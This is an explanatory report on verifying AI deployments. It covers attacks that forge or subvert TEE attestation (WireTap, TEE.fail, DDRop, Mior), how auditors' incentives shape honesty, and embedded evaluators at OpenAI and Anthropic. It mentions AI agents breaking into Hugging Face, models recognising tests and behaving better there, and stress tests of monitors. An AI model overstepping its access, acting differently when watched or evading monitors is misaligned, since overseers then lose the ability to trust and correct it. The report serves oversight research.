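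AMD could not recover so easily. Shen and Qin (2026) recount in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the first versions of AMD's SEV technology gave each chip one permanent signing key. In 2019, Robert Buhren and colleagues showed that an attacker could load an old, faulty version of AMD's firmware, extract the key and forge reports for any firmware version. Updates did not help, because the key stayed the same.

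With SEV-SNP, AMD tied the key to the firmware version. Each chip holds a secret root seed, and the boot code derives a separate seed for each version from 255 down to 0:

seed(255) = root seed, and seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v))

Each firmware version receives only its own seed. An attacker who breaks version 10 can hash its seed to get the seed for version 9, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the seed for version 11. AMD can therefore repair a leak by releasing version 11, as long as the root seed stays secret. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues showed that the root seed can be extracted from three generations of AMD processors by disturbing the chip's voltage, which requires opening the server.

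### WireTap and TEE.fail

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. It gives an attacker access to the traffic between the memory and the processor, including the data that a TEE encrypts. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung et al., 2020) used such access to learn which memory addresses a protected program was using. This kind of setup cost about $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs dismissed physical attacks as too expensive to worry about.

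On 30 September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX in servers with DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they needed less than $1,000 of equipment and less than 45 minutes to extract a signing key. Their forged attestation quotes passed Intel's verification library. They used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain service, which then sent them the secret that protects its users' data.

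TEE.fail followed on 28 October. It works on the newer DDR5 memory and on Intel's TDX, which the hospital in the worked example relied on. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, which its owner already does. Extracting the key takes about 15 minutes according to the engineer at Ritual, and three minutes according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

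WireTap and TEE.fail both exploit the fact that when a server TEE writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical. An observer can therefore learn what certain values look like when encrypted, recognise them later, and with enough matches work out a secret key. Intel's earlier SGX for desktop computers varied the encryption with every write, but protected at most 512 MB of memory. Intel dropped this variation when it extended SGX to servers with up to a terabyte.

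Intel certifies a separate key for each processor, and Chuang and colleagues extracted one. With it they could approve their own attestation keys and sign any quote. The processor was fully updated and had Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". They forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at that level.

They also ran AI software on a machine without any TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer. They did this without stealing a key from a GPU. NVIDIA says it fuses a signing key into each Blackwell GPU at the factory and never exposes it to software. The hospital would be exposed too, because it relies on the CPU's quote to show that its boot program has checked the GPU. If that quote is forged, the boot program may not exist, and nobody checks whether the GPU is in the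 same machine.

The result for AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program running in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors, but they did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

### What one stolen key can do

A verifier normally accepts quotes from any processor that Intel has certified and not revoked. Someone with one processor's key can therefore sign quotes for any number of ordinary computers, each with whatever measurements the relying party expects, even when the server containing that processor is switched off.

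As in the earlier arithmetic, any one of n parties can vouch for anything, but here n is the number of certified processors. If there are a million of them and each has a one-in-a-million chance of having its key stolen this year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A determined attacker has much better odds, because they can buy a server and open it.

Compromising one machine can also expose secrets that it shares with others. All of Secret Network's validators, the computers that run the network, hold the same master key inside their TEEs. Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker can get this key by breaking into one validator's TEE, without forging an attestation.

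Every quote that depends on a stolen Intel key comes with a certificate that identifies the processor the key was stolen from. Intel can revoke that certificate if it learns of the theft, and a verifier could become suspicious if the same processor seemed to be working in 50 data centres. But a thief who forges only one machine would not raise that suspicion. A relying party can also accept only processors on a list, and some blockchain projects have responded to TEE.fail by adopting such lists or custody endorsements.

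### New attacks in 2026

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that interferes with it, from $159 of parts. The interposer drops selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The old data still decrypts correctly, and server TEEs don't check whether it is the latest version. The attacker needs one visit of a few minutes to install the interposer and can do the rest through software.

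On Intel's TDX, the team started a virtual machine with software of their choice and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report containing the false measurement. This attack is harder to contain than a stolen key because Intel has no theft to discover and the quote comes from the processor it names. A list of approved processors would not help if it included the tampered one.

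Intel had recommended TDX's stricter memory mode as a defense against Battering RAM, a similar 2025 attack on DDR4 memory. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack read another customer's memory only in TDX's default mode. The false launch measurement worked in the stricter mode too. The stricter mode therefore helps a hospital that wants to keep its records secret from other people's virtual machines, but not a regulator who wants to know what a machine's owner is running.

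Two attacks on AMD processors, made public in November, need no physical access. *Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, disrupts the chip's security processor at startup, as it sets up the table that protects each page of memory. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), and an attached device such as a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also made a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one. They tested one current-generation chip and suspect that the two previous generations are also affected.

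*SKYFALL* recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine by leaking data that a virtual machine had left in the processor's cache. The attack breaks the secrecy that a valid quote is supposed to guarantee, though it does not forge attestations.

Shen and Qin found a more lasting problem in AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Using software alone, they extracted the root seed from which the chip derives the key for every firmware version. AMD's hash-chain defence depends on that seed staying secret, so they could forge a report for any version, including ones AMD has not yet released.

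AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first half of this attack as an old problem that AMD fixed in 2021. When the researchers reported the second half, AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on the first. That answer is weak because the fix is in newer firmware, and a dishonest operator can install the old firmware, which the chip's permanent boot code will still load. AMD designed the version-specific keys so that customers would notice such a downgrade, but anyone with the root seed can hide it.

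Researchers have reported fewer attacks on GPUs. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack on the memory of desktop and workstation cards that recovered another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 trials, but the paper did not test NVIDIA's attestation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA has closed one gap in the H100 by having the B100 encrypt its own memory. The shortage of GPU attacks is only weak evidence that GPUs are safer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders have had less opportunity to find its faults.

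### What the vendors can repair

| Attack | Access needed | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX keys, 2018 and 2020 | Software | Forged quotes | Microcode updates and new keys |
| AMD SEV key, 2019 | Software | Forged reports | None for those chips; AMD changed the design of later ones |
| WireTap and TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical, plus the operating system | Forged Intel quotes; secrets read on AMD | New processors |
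| Milan root seed, 2026 | Software, including the BIOS | Forged AMD reports for any version | Probably none for those chips |
| DDRop, 2026 | Brief physical access, plus the hypervisor | False measurements on Intel | Probably new processors |
| Mior, 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | False measurements on AMD | Firmware update |
| Skyfall, 2026 | Hypervisor | Secrets read on AMD | Microcode and firmware updates |

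A vendor can usually repair a fault in firmware or microcode, and attestation then lets the relying party require the repair. For example, after a flaw in 2025 that let attackers load false microcode onto AMD processors, AMD made its attestation reports show whether a server had the fix. A browser has no similar way to check whether a CA has updated its servers.

Repairs still take time to reach customers. AMD dated its first fixes for Mior and Skyfall 12 August, but planned to give server makers the full firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Server makers then have to release it, and operators have to install it. Mior is the third attack on the same startup table since October 2025. AMD had fixed a previous one, but Mior uses a separate flaw, so a fully updated server may have other flaws that nobody has reported. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology,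 lists firmware without exploitable vulnerabilities among the things customers have to trust AMD to provide, but AMD's record gives little support for that assumption.

The memory encryption is built into the processor's circuits, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update could not change it. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. The affected Intel processors include the 4th- and 5th-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6, which data centres will probably use for years. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX from later processors in favour of TDX but support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Moving to TDX does not in itself solve the problem, because TEE.fail and DDRop both work on TDX.

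### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD reply that they never promised their products would withstand attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. In an earlier statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against attackers with physical access reading data, and none against them altering or replaying it. It advised relying parties to find out how well a machine's owner protects it. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says the company plans no fix.

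Intel and AMD had stated these limits years earlier, in papers from 2021 and 2020 respectively. But Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the company that runs the server, and that company has physical access to it.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the protection AMD promises, but AMD still issued updates for it. Whether a vendor repairs a physical weakness seems to depend at least partly on whether firmware can fix it.

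#### A guarded cloud data centre

For a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company, the vendors' reply is fairly reasonable. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical security. An outsider could hardly get in to attach an interposer, and a company that ordered its own staff to attach one would face the whistleblower risk that Glaze describes.

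The remaining danger is a person who already has access. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention technicians and contractors, tampering with parts before delivery, and access compelled by a government. A dishonest technician is a greater threat when the attack uses a $159 device that takes minutes to install than when it needs a laboratory.

The hospital also has to know that its server is in the guarded building. The engineer at Ritual explains that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and that anyone can run it on a TDX server at home. The resulting attestation quote looks the same as one from Google, so an attacker who can redirect the hospital's connection could bypass Google's guards.

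SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into such redirection. The researchers examined seven ways of tying a quote to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attack in which a customer verifies a legitimate server but sends encrypted data to a malicious one. The public key in the hospital's quote stops simple substitutions but does not show where the server is. The researchers found the weakness in real systems, including the one WhatsApp uses for private AI processing.

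#### An owner who may be cheating

A regulator may want an AI developer to prove which models it runs in its own data centre. The developer controls the building, the guards and the operating systems, so its engineers can take as long as they like, practise on spare machines, and extract a key before the regulator asks for the first attestation quote. In this setting, the vendors' reply effectively means that attestation does not cover the main threat.

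Under the earlier inequality, a party cheats if its gain G exceeds q × L, where q is the chance of discovery and L is the penalty. The attack equipment costs less than $1,000, which is trivial for a company that trains large models, so it hardly reduces G. The forged quote looks valid, so q stays low unless the regulator has another source of information. Even a large L does little to deter a developer that expects to go undetected.

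Attestation still catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer installing the wrong model, and it forces a dishonest developer to commit deliberate fraud, which its employees might reveal. But the regulator should not treat a quote as proof when the developer may want to cheat. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral company host the machines that produce attestations, so that nobody with a reason to cheat can touch them. That would work for a few servers that test a model, but a developer can hardly hand over a whole data centre. Rival states may not trust even the chip vendor.

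### How often forgery happens

Researchers ran these experiments on their own machines and on test systems, often under favourable conditions, so the results do not measure how often people forge hardware attestations in practice. The Skyfall team, for example, altered the victim's operating system to pause while the key was exposed, although they say a real attacker could get the same effect with another known technique. DDRop's $159 covers the parts but not the labour or the research. The research was probably by far the largest cost, but the team has published its designs, so a later attacker would not have to repeat it.

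The number of published attacks is also a poor measure of risk, because it depends on which products researchers choose to study and how much the vendor lets them see. AMD's long list of flaws may partly reflect the attention its products have received, including from researchers who could read the firmware code AMD published in 2023.

The public record allowed a rough estimate of how often certificate authorities fail, but no similar estimate is possible for processors. A forged quote goes only to the relying party, passes the same checks as a genuine one, and leaves no entry in a public log, so the public record could look much as it does now even if forgery were common.

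A relying party can at least compare the cost of a forgery with its value to an attacker. BuilderNet, one of the blockchain systems that Chuang and colleagues studied, handles millions of dollars a month, and an operator with a forged quote could see other people's trades in advance and profit from them. For that operator, $1,000 of equipment and a few weeks of skilled work would be a small investment. Someone who wants a single hospital's records would probably find it easier to trick an employee into giving up a password.

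## Field evidence on auditors, and the evaluators of AI models

Even with tamper-proof hardware, the hospital would still depend on the evaluator who tested its model for medical errors. A quote can show that the evaluator's report describes the weights now running on the server, but not that the tests were honest or thorough. DigiNotar passed audits before its break-in, so auditors can miss serious faults, but that case does not show how often auditors report falsely or what would make them stop. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on both questions for one kind of auditor.

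### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures the factory's air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. Under the usual practice, the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect the factory to hire somebody else the next year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the usual practice. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

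1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers went back to repeat about a fifth of the readings, chosen at random.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well the original readings agreed with the repeats.

Under the usual practice, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of smoke and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where someone making up a number would probably place it.

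Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the middle of the ranking to cleaner than about 58% of the others. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. In Gujarat, the same auditor's probability p of signing a false statement depended heavily on who paid and who checked, whereas the earlier arithmetic treated p as fixed for each party.

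The changes affected every term of the earlier inequality, in which a party cheats if G > q × L. Random assignment and central payment reduced the gain, G, because an auditor could no longer win next year's contract by pleasing the plant. Repeat readings raised the chance of discovery, q, and paying auditors for accuracy raised the loss, L. But the trial tested these changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed. A regulator who adopted only central payment should not expect the full 80%.

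### Trust seals on websites

The Gujarat plants had to be audited. When certification is voluntary, a dubious organisation may be keener to get it than an honest one. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2006) found this pattern among websites with privacy seals, which are logos indicating that a certifier has approved a site's practices.

Edelman checked which of more than half a million popular sites had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer. He compared the results with ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software downloaded programs from websites and signed up for their mailing lists to check for spyware and junk mail. By SiteAdvisor's ratings, 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

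The likely explanation is that a well-known shop gains little from a seal, while a dubious site can use one to win over visitors who would otherwise leave. A strict certifier would reject such sites, but Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that an issuer may earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 250 of 10,000 sites (2.5%) are bad, and 20% of the bad sites apply for a seal but only 4% of the good ones do. The certifier then gets 50 bad applicants and 390 good ones. Even if it rejects half of the bad applicants and none of the good ones, about 6% of the sites it certifies (25 of 415) are bad, more than twice the share among all sites.

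TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements can be true without contradicting Edelman, as the invented certifier shows. They do suggest that seals may have improved individual sites. Edelman's comparison cannot rule this out, because it shows which sites held seals but not how the seals affected them.

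TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked partly for harmful software. Datamation reports that TRUSTe did not handle cases involving software, and that its website did not explain this exception. Edelman's study therefore partly judged TRUSTe on something it had not promised, though most visitors who saw the logo probably didn't know that. About 95% of the certified sites were fine. A rival scheme, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that its seal was a mildly good sign. Voluntary certification can work, but how well depends on how much the certifier demands.

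### The terms for AI evaluators

Developers of the most advanced AI models also volunteer for outside evaluation, and they set most of the terms. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. In September 2026, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar promise.

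On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started work under such an arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto publication.

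A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms, which are narrower than Anthropic's:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on using what staff tell them |
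| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software scores its attempts | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no published results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

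#### Who chooses and who pays

In Gujarat's new system, the plant chose neither its auditor nor the subject of the audit. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published the areas it wants evaluators to cover and the principles it wants them to follow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company would want to vet outsiders who will see its unreleased models, but it could use the same power to keep out critics.

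Evaluators differ in what they receive from the AI companies they evaluate. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and a workspace. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests the firm values its independence.

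Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because an evaluator without access has little to report. OpenAI decides on each of Transluce's further requests, and the two intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027, with details still to settle. Transluce could therefore lose access or the later assessment if it annoys OpenAI, much as an auditor in Gujarat could lose next year's contract. However, Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would make any retaliation easier to see.

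#### What they may see

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx says that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

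Von Arx is right that the terms fall short of the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Still, it will get two kinds of access that few outsiders have had. It will be able to examine at least one unreleased model and read raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

#### Who can hold back a finding

None of the published terms lets a company suppress a report simply because the conclusion is unwelcome, but they do give companies some control over the evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI attests, a reader who trusts Apollo Research because it is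 independent of OpenAI is relying on OpenAI's word for that point. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

Transluce cannot publish results on unreleased models. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public depends on that committee to act on anything Transluce has to leave out. Leaving out unreleased models is a serious omission. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release.

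METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a hard test of Anthropic's terms. METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

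METR was allowed to say that material had been cut from its report, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. That is better than a silent cut, but readers still cannot check the reasoning. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee in Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the report. In its reply of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic refused to give the committee the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

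Earlier in the year, redactions had mattered much less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had held back anything further that was important to its conclusions. Two reports are too few to establish a trend, but the commercial value of a secret and its relevance to risk may well rise together. Redactions would then hide more from the public as its need for the information grew.

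### Why a capability is harder to attest than a configuration

Two verifiers who compare the same hash with the same reference value will agree, but two evaluators who study the same evidence about a model may not. METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence about the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company's own evaluator would have had an obvious reason not to publish that, so the disagreement is a good sign of METR's independence. It also means that whoever signs a capability report is vouching for a judgement on which competent people can differ.

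#### Tests give a lower bound

Let s(e) be a model's success rate on some task when people use method e, which covers the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. What a relying party wants to know is the highest value of s(e) over every method that anyone might use. An evaluator can try only a few methods, so

best tested score ≤ best possible score

Success on a test shows that the model has the ability, unless the answers were in its training data. A model that fails may still have the ability, because other methods might work where these did not.

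Chance widens the gap. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, and an evaluator runs 60 attempts. The probability that all 60 fail is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, so the evaluator will more often than not see no sign of the ability. Someone who makes 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

A test can also take place at the wrong time. Evaluators used to receive mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Even an honest and careful evaluator of the finished model could have missed it.

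#### Effort and tools change the result

OpenAI recently worked with METR on a stress test of its monitors, which are meant to catch misbehaving models, and has provisionally agreed to another, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. The result of a stress test depends on how hard the testers try. A team with a day and a written description might truthfully report that it knew of no way past a monitor, even though a team with a month and full access might have found one. Reports should therefore state the effort along with the result.

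OpenAI's new agreement with METR reflects this. METR may choose its own priorities within the training run, sample from intermediate versions of the model and run experiments to draw out bad behaviour. But if it finds nothing, the result will cover only that run, with the access and resources OpenAI agreed to provide.

A report can also go out of date after the evaluator signs it, because better tools or prompts may enable the same model to do more.

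#### Models can behave differently under test

Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, among the main reasons testing a finished model is not enough. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it adds that its joint work with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

If a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of their tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to 5%. Pollution auditors have a similar problem because a plant can run its filters only on the day of a visit, but unannounced visits largely solve it. Evaluators can't easily surprise a model that recognises tests from their content.

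Access to internal records gives evaluators two sources of evidence that they can't get by testing only the public version of a model. The model's raw chain of thought may reveal that it suspects a test, and logs of ordinary use show what it did when it wasn't being tested. Apollo Research will examine both at OpenAI, including whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine its controls.

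### What carries over from plants and websites

The best-supported lesson from Gujarat is that a paid auditor's honesty depends on how the audit is arranged, and nothing about AI makes that less likely to be true. Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund that an outside body manages, and Anthropic has said it would prefer a similar system.

Random assignment is harder with so few organisations. METR's report in the spring covered four companies. An evaluator that loses one of four developers loses a quarter of its market, compared with 2% of the business for a pollution auditor who loses one of 50 clients. Evaluators also specialise, so a lottery could assign an expert on the inner workings of models to test for biological weapons risks. METR now evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, so a blind spot in its methods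 would affect both evaluations.

Scarcity also gives evaluators some power. A plant in Gujarat could drop a strict auditor without anyone noticing, but if METR quit working with Anthropic, journalists would report it widely. An evaluator caught slanting one report would probably lose its reputation with every developer and government at once. These pressures encourage honesty and have no equivalent in the Gujarat data.

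Repeat checks probably matter most, and they are the hardest part to transfer to AI evaluation. An engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the two readings against a legal limit. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge the reasoning themselves and need only trust the evaluators not to lie outright. This would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies. Publishing evidence would work rather like the repeat readings in Gujarat, but only for evidence that isn't redacted.

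A funder could also test evaluators directly by hiding an ability in a model and seeing who finds it. This would measure competence better than honesty, because an evaluator who knows the funder has hidden something has a strong incentive to report it.

Edelman's result needs more adjustment to apply to AI developers. Four large developers are too few for a statistical comparison of evaluated and unevaluated companies, and those that invite evaluators in may be more careful than the rest. Selection is more likely to affect what gets evaluated. A developer that chooses which model, training run and questions an evaluator examines can leave out the parts it is worried about, even if every report on the rest is true. OpenAI's evaluators can at least publish the limits of their access, information that TRUSTe's logo did not convey.

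The hospital can have its model checked more easily than the public can with Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the hospital's model has open weights and any evaluator can test it without asking the developer. As in Gujarat, a group of hospitals could pool the fees, choose evaluators at random and pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. With a closed model, the second team would need the developer's permission.

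## Prototypes that attest AI tests, safeguards and configurations

The developer of a closed model may refuse a second test because the evaluator could copy the weights. The evaluator doesn't want the developer to see the test questions and train the model on them. They could avoid both problems by running the test inside a TEE that neither controls and having the hardware sign the score. Researchers have built prototypes of this idea and several related ones. Apple, Meta and Google already run AI services in which a phone verifies the server before sending any data.

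### A signed test score

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for such a test and built a prototype. The evaluator first agrees on the test program and the questions with a regulator. The test then works like this:

1. A TEE starts from a published software image and generates a new key pair. It produces a quote that covers its measurements and the public key.
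2. The developer and the evaluator each check the quote. The developer then uploads the model, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it, and the evaluator uploads the test program and questions in the same way.
3. The TEE hashes everything it received and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either side's code from interfering with the record.
4. The test program outputs a single overall score.
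5. The TEE signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a log.

Another TEE later runs the model for users. It fetches the statement from the log, refuses to load a model with a different hash, and signs a record of each prompt and answer together with the model's score. A user who gets a harmful answer can show this record to the regulator as evidence that the test missed something.

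If the hospital's evaluator had worked this way, the hospital would no longer have to take the evaluator's word that the tests ran on these weights and produced the published score. The hospital would still rely on the evaluator to choose good questions. It would also rely on the regulator to have read them, because the questions are secret and the log contains only their hash.

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, so Amazon runs the cloud, supplies the protected environment and signs the result. The developer and the evaluator don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware.

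#### What the prototype cost

The enclave had no GPU and little memory, so the team used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and quantised it. Quantising means storing each weight less precisely, in this case with about 4 bits instead of 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared the enclave with an ordinary CPU server and a GPU:

| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
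|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for an ordinary CPU without the enclave. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only 10% but roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with TEE support to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

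The quantised model has a different hash from the original, so the protocol has an optional first step in which a TEE quantises the model and signs a statement that the small version came from the large one. A developer could then test the small version and offer customers the large one. But the statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the large model did 7.5 points better on the knowledge test, partly because of its greater precision. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the small model's score would have understated the large model's ability.

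The score also depends on chance. The same 4-bit model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% in three different set-ups, because it chose its words partly at random. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 points, so differences like these are normal. A developer who repeated the test ten times and published only the best result could gain a few points without forging anything. To prevent this, the log would have to record the start of every run, including those the developer abandons.

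### A signature that a safety filter ran

Someone who chats with an AI agent on Telegram can't tell whether its developer really uses the guardrail they advertise. A guardrail is a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs and can block them. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a way to prove that the guardrail is in use.

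The developer puts the guardrail inside a published wrapper program and starts the wrapper in a Nitro Enclave, which measures it. The developer then loads the agent, which stays private and unmeasured. The wrapper passes the agent's messages through the guardrail. For each response, the enclave signs the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the response. The user calculates the expected measurement from the published code and compares it with the signed measurement.

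The team tried to cheat by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times, and the response 100 times. The check detected every attempt.

Running in the enclave made the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower and the guardrails 28% to 30% slower. Signing added 0.1 seconds, and the user's check took 0.005 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. The difference is about $130 a month, which most businesses could afford.

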